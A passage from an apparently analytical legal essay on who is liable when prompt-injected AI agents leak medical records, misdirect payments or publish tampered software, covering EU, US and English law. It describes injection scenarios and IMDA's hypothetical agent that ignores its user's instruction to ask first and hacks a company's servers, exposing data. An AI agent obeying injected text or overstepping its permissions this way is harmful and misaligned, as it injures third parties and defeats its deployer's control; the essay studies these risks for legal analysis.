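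Ordinary instructions, such as telling the agent to sort bug reports by urgency, would rarely meet that test. Connecting the agent to public bug reports increases the risk, but the seller of a coding agent has probably foreseen that use. Further training on the firm's own data could qualify if it changed the agent's performance in an unforeseen and dangerous way. Giving the agent new tools is the clearest case. If the seller offered an agent for sorting reports and the firm gave it the credentials to publish software, the firm changed the agent's purpose and created a new hazard.

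The firm might reply that the seller let customers connect any tool they liked. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, so the modification could still be outside the seller's control. The seller's risk assessment would then be important, because a connection already considered in it would not count as a substantial modification.

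The machine owners have a simpler argument that does not depend on who made the coding agent. The firm is the manufacturer of the software it publishes, and the tampered update made that software unsafe. A manufacturer can often avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after it supplied the product, but Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control.

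The firm's best defence is a recital that excuses a manufacturer if someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. The firm would argue that the injector did this. The owners would reply that the firm's agent released the update, using permissions the firm had given it. The owners seem to have the better argument, at least if the court treats the agent as the firm's tool. The defence would be stronger after an intrusion like the one at Cline, where a person with a stolen credential published the bad release.

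### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove without introducing strict liability, partly through a rebuttable presumption, in some circumstances, that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. It would also have helped with claims for losses outside the product liability rules, including claims against deployers.

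The presumption might have helped the patients in the records case. They lost because the filter that the clinic carelessly omitted would probably not have stopped the leak. Under the presumption, the clinic would have had to prove that the filter would have made no difference, and good logs might have let it do so.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore remain subject to each country's ordinary rules of proof. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were divided in October over bringing such rules back. A Green member argued that "if a phone charger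 explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

### Product liability in the United States and England

US product liability is mostly state law. Many courts follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which applies to businesses that sell or distribute defective products. It covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, and generally leaves purely financial loss to contract law. So, as in the EU, product liability is of little use in the invoice case or to most of the patients in the records case.

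Courts have not settled whether an AI agent is a product. Section 19 defines products as tangible goods, plus other things that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way, and it excludes services. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used to help decide whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

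In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey doubt that either label can work for all AI. They would let negligence, product liability, strict liability or legislation govern, depending on the application and the kind of harm. That seems sensible for agents, since a coding tool sold to thousands of firms has more in common with a product than does an assistant that one clinic configured for itself.

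Some arguments about reasonableness would remain even if an agent were treated as a product. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that the 1998 *Restatement* moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test that resembles negligence. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A claimant could point to the design described earlier, which keeps outside text away from the planning model. That design completed somewhat fewer tasks than an undefended agent, so a jury would have to decide whether the extra safety was worth the lost usefulness. Some states, including California, also let claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

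Liability for manufacturing defects is still strict. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A claimant who showed that a model's training had neglected prompt injection might then not need to propose an alternative design. The model provider would object that a manufacturing defect usually affects one unit among thousands, whereas every copy of the model has the same weakness.

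Even if the agent is a defective product, most deployers use it rather than sell it. In *Magrine v. Krasnica* (1967), a dentist's needle broke in a patient's jaw because of a hidden defect. A New Jersey court refused to hold the dentist strictly liable because he had used the needle, not sold it. The clinic in the records case is in a similar position. Two years later, in *Newmark v. Gimbel's*, the state's highest court held that a beauty salon could be strictly liable for a lotion it applied to a customer's hair, because the customer had in effect paid for both the lotion and the service. A company that charges customers for access to its agent looks more like the salon.

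In the package case, the software firm uses the coding agent and distributes the tampered update. The update departed from the firm's intended design before it reached anyone, which fits the definition of a manufacturing defect. If a court treats the software as a product, owners whose machines failed could recover without proving that the firm was careless. The firm could not compare the injector's interference to tampering on a shop's shelves, because the interference happened before the firm's system released the product.

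England has kept rules based on the EU's 1985 directive in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act applies to "goods" and electricity, and courts have not settled whether it covers software delivered online. It excludes purely financial loss and damage to business property.

### Dangerous activities and animals

Strict liability for dangerous activities applies to whoever carries on the activity, so deployers could be directly liable. The leading English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The reservoir's owner was liable, though not personally at fault, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

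Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, partly because its creators admit that they do not know what good or bad results it could produce. The usual US test requires that the activity not be in common use and that it create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The risk of injection does remain despite reasonable care, but an agent that pays invoices poses little physical danger, and the argument weakens as more businesses use agents. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) warns against applying the standard for dynamite users and lion tamers to all AI, although it accepts that the difficulty of proving negligence or a defect makes this tempting.

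Even if a court accepted the analogy, the injector's involvement might defeat the claim in England. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked an upstairs washbasin and left the tap running, which flooded a tenant's stock below. The Privy Council held that the building's owner was not liable, partly because a stranger had caused the flood maliciously. Alaska's Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). Thieves had blown up an explosives store to hide their theft, and the companies responsible for the store were still strictly liable for the damage.

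Animals are a closer parallel because they can respond to a stranger's commands. In *Baker v Snell* (1908), a pub worker set his employer's savage dog on a housemaid with the words "Go it, Bob". The English Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, and two of the judges thought someone who knowingly keeps a savage animal is liable even if a third party's wrongful act causes the attack. Legislation has since replaced the English common law on animals.

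*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) mentions the similar US rule for domestic animals, which applies if the owner knows or has reason to know that the animal is abnormally dangerous for its kind. After so many public warnings, a deployer has reason to know about prompt injection. But the weakness is normal in language models, so a claimant would have to compare the clinic's assistant to a tiger rather than to an unusually dangerous dog. A tiger's owner is strictly liable because the whole species is dangerous.

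Mukherjee and Chang see only a partial parallel between AI agents and animals. They would adopt strict or no-fault schemes because human and machine contributions to an outcome can be inseparable. That reason is weaker in many injection cases, since a log containing the hidden text can show where the harmful instruction came from.

*Just Strict Liability* offers a better reason for making deployers pay. It justifies strict liability on the ground that someone chose to delegate work that affects other people to something that cannot exercise care, as the clinic did when it gave its receptionist's work to software. This argument applies even if the software is not unusually dangerous, but that means it could also cover a great deal of ordinary automation.

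### Whether careful deployers should pay

Hawthorne's question, whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk, also matters economically because strict liability affects how much people use agents as well as how carefully. In the earlier calculation, the clinic paid $30,000 a year for human approval, which left $8,000 of expected harm to patients. If the clinic is liable only for negligence, it will find the assistant worthwhile once it saves more than $30,000 in staff time. Suppose it saves $34,000. The clinic gains $4,000, but its patients bear $8,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the clinic would have to compensate them for that harm, so it would give up the assistant. Either rule would encourage the clinic to pay for approval, which prevents more harm than it costs.

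Suppose the assistant also gives patients faster answers worth $10,000 a year, for which the clinic cannot charge. The total benefit is $44,000 and the total cost is $38,000, so the assistant is worth having. A strictly liable clinic would still give it up, because the clinic would save $34,000 but bear the full $38,000 cost. Herbosch identifies benefits to other people, complexity and opacity as the main reasons to adjust the law for AI. Herbosch thinks AI otherwise resembles traditional products closely enough that tort law needs targeted refinements rather than a new regime.

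Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from people who encounter it unknowingly, such as hospital patients. The case for strict liability is stronger for the patients, who cannot reduce or refuse the risk. The numbers above are not enough to decide whether deployers should be strictly liable, because nobody has measured the benefits or the remaining harm for real deployments.

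Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than twenty lawyers, academics, officials and industry representatives, including employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI, to consider the same choice. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) uses the example of Alice, who tells her personal agent to book a popular class at midnight. The agent cannot reach a document containing her details because the company hosting it is doing maintenance. Although Alice has told the agent to ask before high-impact actions, it hacks the company's servers and exposes other customers' data.

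The group faced the same problem of loss that remains after everyone has taken care, although no injector was involved. The victims might fail in negligence because they had no close relationship with the agent's provider, or because hacking was too remote a consequence of using a booking assistant. Most of the group still thought the common law could deal with many cases, though at considerable cost to claimants. Some favoured strict liability because it would spare victims the technical dispute over who was at fault. One version would make a single company pay first and then recover contributions from the others.

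Some of the group's critics of strict liability feared that liability without clear limits would deter companies from offering agents at all. This is a serious concern in the package case, where one release can reach thousands of strangers. Others thought that users would become careless and that companies would lose their reason to invest in safeguards, since careful and careless companies would be treated alike. Patients have no control over the clinic's assistant, so the concern about careless users does not apply to them. The concern about safeguards is overstated, because a careful company has fewer accidents to pay for. With approval, the clinic would expect to pay $8,000 a year in compensation instead of $80,000.

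Within tort law, only strict liability would make a careful deployer pay for the remaining harm, but a strict rule helps only if it covers the victim's kind of loss. The EU directive is strict, yet it gives nothing to most of the patients or to the supplier. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal no-fault scheme for some AI harms, modelled on workers' compensation. For financial AI, it instead supports strict liability for "execution failures". A payment sent to the wrong account might be one, but Logue is writing about AI that provides financial services to clients, and the supplier in the invoice case is not the manufacturer's client.

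IMDA's group also discussed narrower forms of strict liability. A legislature could restrict it to high-risk uses or to dealings with consumers, cap the damages, or limit it to harm suffered by people within one or two steps of the agent's action. In the package case, a one-step limit might cover the owners who installed the update but not a neighbouring business to which the malware later spread. A rule for high-risk uses could cover the clinic's assistant because of the records it can open, and a cap would make the clinic's exposure easier to insure. The patients would then receive some compensation, though perhaps not for their full loss, for a leak that the clinic could not reasonably have prevented.

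## Duties under data protection, AI and consumer protection law

Most of the patients in the records case get nothing under product liability law, but in Europe, data protection law fills much of that gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main statute on personal data, requires organisations to keep the data they use secure. An organisation that fails to do so can owe compensation to the people affected. The UK has kept a very similar version of the regulation.

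The duty concerns the clinic's precautions, so a clinic that keeps paper files in an unlocked shed has broken it before anyone steals them. A court can therefore find a breach without deciding whether the assistant's act was the clinic's own. The patients need not show that the assistant resembled an employee, or that the clinic rather than the injector was using it.

### What the GDPR requires of the clinic

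The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The clinic chose to answer tickets with an assistant connected to patient files, so it is the controller. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats an AI agent as one of the means a controller chooses. A vendor that runs the assistant for the clinic would normally be a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, an agent's technical autonomy does not change how the GDPR allocates responsibility between controller and processor.

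Article 32 requires controllers and processors to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to secure personal data. What is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm would be. The article's examples include encryption and regular testing of the measures. A clinic that never tested its assistant against prompt injection would find it harder to show that its measures were appropriate.

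Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by an infringement, including non-material damage such as distress. A controller is exempt if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

### The Bulgarian tax agency case

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) applied these articles to a criminal attack in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and put personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them, VB, claimed about €510 because she feared that someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her. A Bulgarian court dismissed the claim because outsiders had carried out the attack and VB had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative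 Court asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

The GDPR requires controllers to manage risk, not eliminate it, so a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The clinic can therefore argue that nobody knows how to make a language model immune to prompt injection.

But the clinic must then prove that its security was appropriate. The CJEU placed the burden of proof on the controller because the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove what was wrong with a system they could not inspect. In a negligence claim, the 2,000 patients would have to identify the missing precaution themselves.

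A national court must first identify the risks of a breach, including their likelihood and severity, and then decide whether the clinic's measures were appropriate to those risks. In the records case, the risk is serious even before the court considers any safeguards, because strangers write the tickets and the assistant can open every patient's file, which contains medical information.

At the second stage, the court must examine how the measures worked in practice as well as how the controller meant to comply. A line in the assistant's standing instructions telling it to ignore commands in tickets will help the clinic little unless the clinic can show that the line had much effect. In *GP v juris* (2024), the CJEU held that a controller cannot escape liability just by showing that someone acting under its authority disobeyed instructions, so the clinic would struggle to escape liability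 by blaming software.

The CJEU also held that a national court must not treat an expert's report as always necessary, or as sufficient by itself to settle the matter. A clinic that produced only its model provider's published attack success rates would be in a weak position, particularly because the tests behind those rates did not involve the clinic's own tools and permissions.

### Whether the injector excuses the clinic

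The Bulgarian agency also argued that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by people who did not work for it. The CJEU rejected this as a complete defence. A breach committed by cybercriminals is attributable to the controller only if the controller made it possible by failing in one of its GDPR duties. Even then, the controller can avoid liability by proving that its failure did not cause the damage.

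This could help the patients who lost in negligence because the missing filter would have stopped only 40% of successful attacks. Under Article 82, the clinic would have to prove that the missing filter made no difference. An English judge decides what is more likely than not, so a 60% chance that the leak would have happened anyway might be enough. Courts in some other countries, such as Germany, generally require firmer proof. The clinic could also note that the CJEU listed a causal link among the conditions for a claim, which suggests that patients also have something to prove. The court did not explain how the two statements fit together.

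A clinic that proves its security was appropriate should defeat this claim. A week after the Bulgarian ruling, the CJEU confirmed in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* that liability under Article 82 requires fault, which courts presume unless the controller disproves it. Patients could therefore go uncompensated for leaks that happen even though the clinic required human approval and took every other worthwhile precaution.

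The patients could also argue that the clinic disclosed their medical records without any lawful basis, which would infringe the GDPR even if its security was good. In the Bulgarian case, hackers entered the agency's system and took the data, whereas the clinic's own assistant sent the files. This again raises the question of whether the assistant's act was the clinic's, which the Bulgarian ruling does not resolve.

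### Compensation for fear of misuse

The patients can claim compensation before anybody misuses their records. The CJEU held that fear of future misuse can be non-material damage, and that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. But each claimant must prove they suffered the damage, and the court must check that the fear is well founded in the circumstances.

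That should not be difficult in the records case, since someone planted instructions to obtain the files. It would be harder if the clinic's logs showed that the message had bounced. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a shop's staff handed a customer's documents to the wrong person and recovered them about half an hour later. The CJEU held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough if nobody had read the data.

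Individual awards may be small. In a 2024 case about data copied from Facebook profiles, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that €100 could be appropriate for mere loss of control over the data. At that rate, the clinic would owe its 2,000 patients €200,000. Medical records might justify more. However, each patient would have to bring a claim or join a collective one, and many will not do so for €100.

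English patients could rely on similar rules. UK courts do not have to follow CJEU judgments made after 2020, but they may take them into account. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pensions administrator posted police officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. The Court of Appeal held that the officers' claims did not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness and that they did not have to prove anyone had opened the envelopes. A fear of misuse still had to be well founded. The statutory claim is valuable in England because in *Warren v DSG Retail* the customer's privacy and negligence claims failed, but the data protection claim survived.

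### Reporting the leak

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Article 34 requires it to also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. The clinic would have to do both after sending 2,000 medical files to an unknown attacker.

The GDPR's definition of a breach covers accidental as well as unlawful disclosures, so the clinic would not avoid these duties by arguing that the assistant had merely malfunctioned. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* describes a breach reported to the Dutch regulator that involved no attacker. An employee of a medical practice had typed patients' data into a chatbot.

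An injected agent may give no sign that anything has gone wrong. The assistant could send the files and then mark the ticket as resolved. The 72-hour notification period starts only when the clinic becomes aware of the breach, but a clinic that cannot detect such a transfer may already be violating Article 32.

Under the GDPR, regulators can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a security failure or a missed notification. Those limits double for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles. Regulators can impose a fine even when criminals were involved. In March 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS, £3.07 million after hackers got in through a customer account that lacked multi-factor authentication.

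### What data protection authorities have said about agents

Regulators began to address AI agents directly in early 2026. In a January report on agentic AI, the ICO stated that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they develop or deploy. Its examples of poor implementation included connecting an agent to databases it does not need and having no way to monitor it, stop it or control what it shares. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* notes that the report is not formal guidance.

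The ICO's *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (14 May 2026) lists indirect prompt injection among the main AI-powered risks. The ICO expects several layers of defence, so that if one fails, the others contain the damage. It also recommends giving systems access only to what they need and watching for unexpected data transfers. It says organisations whose AI tools process high-risk personal data should assess the impact and protect those tools against attack. Given this advice, a UK clinic could not easily claim that prompt injection falls outside its security duties.

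The Dutch authority went further on 12 February, warning against using OpenClaw and similar agents because of the risk of data breaches and account takeovers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI* reports that the authority also advised against running such agents on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data, and reminded organisations that it could fine them.

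The AEPD's guidance, also from February, is the most useful for judging the records case. It adopts a "Rule of 2", which began as advice on browser security and which Meta and others have adapted for AI agents. An agent should not do all three of the following without human supervision:

- process input that the organisation does not control;
- access sensitive information;
- take actions automatically.

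The clinic's assistant does all three. The AEPD gives a similar example of an agent that reads incoming email, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and replies automatically. It concludes that organisations should not allow this configuration. The clinic could comply by requiring an employee to approve each action, removing the assistant's access to patient files or stopping it from reading unchecked tickets.

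The rule is easy to apply but cruder than Article 32. Strictly applied, it would forbid an assistant restricted to one patient's file per ticket, because even that file is sensitive. A court applying Article 32 must consider the likelihood and severity of harm, so it could accept the restriction as appropriate. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum and a starting point for analysis, and its guidance does not bind courts. Still, a clinic that ignored the rule and had no safeguard of comparable strength would struggle to meet its burden of proof.

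The AEPD also tells organisations to accept that complex systems will fail and to plan how to limit the harm. This advice supports the clinic's argument that a leak does not prove fault, but it also means the clinic should have a plan for stopping the assistant and tracing what it sent.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk AI system between its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it. The system's provider and the model's provider can be different companies. For example, a company that builds a medical assistant on a rented model is the provider of that assistant.

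Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the provider must make a high-risk system resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Prompt injection fits that description well. The provider's security measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a single successful injection does not prove a breach.

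Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 does not directly require a deployer to make the system resistant to injection. But if the provider's instructions require human approval before the system sends medical records, a clinic that turns off this approval breaches Article 26.

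Most deployers' agents will fall outside these rules. In answers to Dutch parliamentary questions (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)*), State Secretary Aerdts gave two examples of high-risk assistants, one that assesses pupils and one used as a medical device. The clinic's assistant might be high-risk if it sorted emergency patients by urgency, but probably not if it only answered questions about appointments and test results. The payment agent and the coding agent are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

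A clinic that builds a high-risk assistant for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it has the Article 15 duty as well as the Article 26 duties. Aerdts told parliament that organisations may not use a high-risk system for a given purpose if nobody can mitigate its risks. Mitigating a risk does not require removing it, so high-risk systems are not banned merely because prompt injection has no complete fix.

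None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as education and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A leak in 2026 therefore cannot involve a breach of Article 15 or 26, although the GDPR applies in full.

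Once the duties apply, regulators can fine providers and deployers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small companies. The Act gives victims no right to compensation, so a patient would have to rely on the breach in another kind of claim. Under German law, a person who breaks a statute intended to protect others can be liable in tort to the people it protects, but a court would have to decide whether each article of the Act has that purpose. A breach could also trigger the presumption of defect in the new product liability rules, but that would not help patients whose only loss is the leak.

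The breach of duty must also be connected to the harm. If the clinic turned off a required approval step and the assistant then sent out the files, the connection is clear. If the clinic deleted its logs after five months, the deletion did not cause the leak, but it may leave the clinic unable to prove under the GDPR that its security was adequate.

### The FTC's power over poor security

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. A US clinic would usually be subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which requires reasonable safeguards but does not let patients sue for a breach. For businesses in general, the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act.

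A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended harm. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC could in principle act against a clinic before anyone had injected instructions into its AI agent.

Khanna cites the FTC's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess as a precedent for a duty to guard against prompt injection. Guess had left its website open to SQL injection, and a visitor used the flaw to read customers' card numbers. But the FTC accused Guess of deception, not unfairness, because the company had told customers that it always stored their data in encrypted form. The settlement therefore gives limited support for a duty on companies that make no such promise.

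A better precedent is the FTC's 2006 settlement with CardSystems, a payment processor that had also suffered an SQL injection attack. The FTC treated CardSystems' poor security as unfair in itself, partly because the company had not adopted simple, cheap and readily available defences. Both cases settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning.

A federal appeals court considered the FTC's unfairness power in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Hackers had broken into the hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that the hackers had obtained the card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. It also alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls properly.

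Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimise the business itself. The Third Circuit disagreed, because a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if its conduct was not the most immediate cause. The court cited § 449 of the *Restatement*, the same rule on third parties' crimes that would help the clinic's patients in a negligence claim. Wyndham also complained that nobody had told it what level of security the law required. The court replied that the statute gave fair notice by requiring a comparison of costs and benefits. The ruling only allowed the FTC's case to continue, and the parties settled later that year.

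### How far the SQL analogy holds

A successful prompt injection attack is much weaker evidence of bad security than a successful SQL injection attack, because SQL injection has a known and inexpensive fix and prompt injection does not. A company that left the SQL flaw in place had little excuse, but the FTC could not accuse a clinic of failing to install such a fix for prompt injection.

It could still object to what the clinic let the model do. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. It recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software rules that limit the system's actions whatever the model produces. For example, a rule could block any message containing more than one patient's file. Such rules are well understood and often cheap, like the defences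 that CardSystems left out.

For this reason, *Wyndham* fits the records case better than either SQL injection case. The FTC alleged that several weaknesses together made a theft likely, not that Wyndham had missed one decisive fix. Against the clinic, it could list unrestricted access to files and the lack of approval and monitoring. The patients could not have avoided the leak, since they did not control the assistant and may not have known about it. In the earlier calculation, approval prevented more harm than it cost, so the clinic would find it hard to show that the benefits of omitting it outweighed the injury. With the better model, approval did not prevent more harm than it cost, so the FTC's argument on that point would fail.

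Deception is easier to prove because no known defense fully prevents outsiders from manipulating an agent. A company that tells customers its agent is immune is promising something that neither OpenAI nor Britain's cybersecurity agency thinks anyone can deliver. *Guess* is a close precedent for such a case, and the FTC need not prove that the company's precautions were unreasonable. A deployer can avoid this problem by describing its safeguards accurately.

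The FTC's order would also have to be specific. The agency once ordered a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable security programme after a file on about 9,300 patients became available on a file-sharing network. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit set that order aside because it was too vague to enforce. The FTC could much more easily defend an order limiting the clinic's assistant to one patient's file per ticket than an order to prevent prompt injection, which would be vague and impossible to obey.

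Even if the FTC wins, the patients might receive no money. Individuals cannot sue under Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of obtaining court-ordered refunds. Many state consumer protection statutes allow private claims but often require a loss of money or property. A patient who can prove only a well-founded fear of misuse therefore has a much better statutory claim in Europe than in most of the United States.

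## When a redirected agent breaks into another computer system

Injected text can also send an agent into other people's computers. In the package case, the tampered update puts hostile code on 4,000 machines. Suppose the injector had also told the coding agent to use an old password it found in the firm's files, log in to a customer's server that the firm had no right to enter, and copy the database. A person who did that would be a hacker, but hacking offences generally require a guilty mind. The injector had one but never logged in to the server. The firm's software did log in, but the firm didn't intend it to.

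### What US hacking law requires

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Four of its offences could apply.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Main difficulty in an injection case |
|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation, or beyond it, that obtains information | The injector did not log in, and the deployer did not intend the access |
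| § 1030(a)(4) | The same kind of access, done knowingly and with intent to defraud, that obtains something of value | The same |
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and intentionally causing damage | The deployer intended no damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation that recklessly causes damage | The deployer did not intend the access |

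The Supreme Court interpreted exceeding authorised access narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department's policy forbade such searches, but his login gave him access. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that part of the database was open to him whatever his reasons for using it. It asked whether the gates were "up or down", meaning whether a person can enter a system or a particular area within it. It left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and policies also do.

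Khanna concludes that an injection can succeed without anyone passing a closed gate. The injector writes only where they are free to write, such as on their own web page. The agent has permission to read that page, and then acts with credentials its deployer gave it. The argument is strongest when the agent stays inside the deployer's own systems, as the clinic's assistant does in the records case. It is weaker for the customer's server, where the gate was closed to the firm and all its employees. In that case, a court would have to decide whose access was unauthorised.

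### The injector as the offender

Under the innocent-agent doctrine, criminal law treats someone who commits a crime through an unwitting person as the one who did the act. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a young child gave it to the baby. The baby died, and the mother was guilty of murder.

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), the US federal version of this rule, a person who wilfully causes an act to be done is punishable as if they had done it, provided the act would be an offence if they or someone else performed it directly. The section does not require the intermediary to be a person, so it could cover an AI agent. State laws based on the Model Penal Code are harder to apply to an AI agent because the Code refers to causing an "innocent or irresponsible person" to act.

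The doctrine answers much of Khanna's argument by making the injector's access rights the ones that matter. The injector has no right to open patient files, even though the clinic's assistant does. Similarly, a visitor who tricks a caretaker into fetching papers from a locked room can't use the caretaker's key as a defence. Van Buren is a poor comparison because, unlike the injector, he had his own login.

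A defendant could object that courts developed the doctrine for human intermediaries, and that an injector cannot predict how a language model will respond. An older case weakens that objection. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread through flaws in email and other programs to computers he had never logged in to. It spread much faster than he expected. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, partly because he had not used those programs in any way related to their intended function. Khanna quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who makes a similar point about SQL injection and considers it illegal. The same reasoning could apply to prompt injection, because an agent that reads bug reports is not meant to follow instructions in them.

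Khanna would amend the CFAA so that "exceeds authorized access" includes cases in which someone compels an authorised system to act outside its user's objectives. This would remove some doubt about whether the statute covers injectors. But because the new wording would describe access by the deployer's agent, it could also cover deployers who are victims of injection unless Congress kept the intent requirement.

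### What else the injector risks

The offence of causing damage avoids the dispute about gates, because § 1030(a)(5)(A) does not require the offender to access anything. Khanna doubts whether ordinary language counts as a "program, information, code, or command". "Information" seems broad enough to cover a sentence, and an injected order is close to a command. Intent to cause damage is harder to prove. The CFAA defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems, so this offence fits the package case better than the records case, where the clinic still has its files.

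In the invoice case, prosecutors would probably prefer wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison and requires no proof of access to a computer. Failed injections can also be crimes, since the CFAA covers attempts. The injector's purpose still matters. Nobody would prosecute Khanna, for example, for opening an article with a line telling AI readers that they find it insightful.

English law applies to injectors more easily. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data, if they know the access is unauthorised. An injector who makes the clinic's assistant fetch patient files does this. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems is narrower, because it obliges member states to criminalise unauthorised access only where the offender infringes a security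 measure. An injector who merely writes a sentence in a support ticket may not infringe one.

Security researchers face some of the same risk. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, but that policy does not stop a system's owner from suing. Khan tested his injection on a copy of Cline's project, which was therefore legally sensible as well as considerate.

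A lawyer or party who hides instructions to AI tools in a court filing faces a more immediate penalty. Federal judges can impose sanctions under Rule 11 for filings made for an improper purpose, and they have an inherent power to punish bad faith. They don't have to find that the instruction worked or that anyone broke into a computer.

### When a deployer's knowledge could make it guilty

A company generally has criminal intent only if one of its people does, and nobody at the software firm wanted to enter the customer's server. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the present CFAA to address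 the recent intrusions by AI companies' own agents. A deployer whose agent was following an outsider's instructions has an even better defence than those companies.

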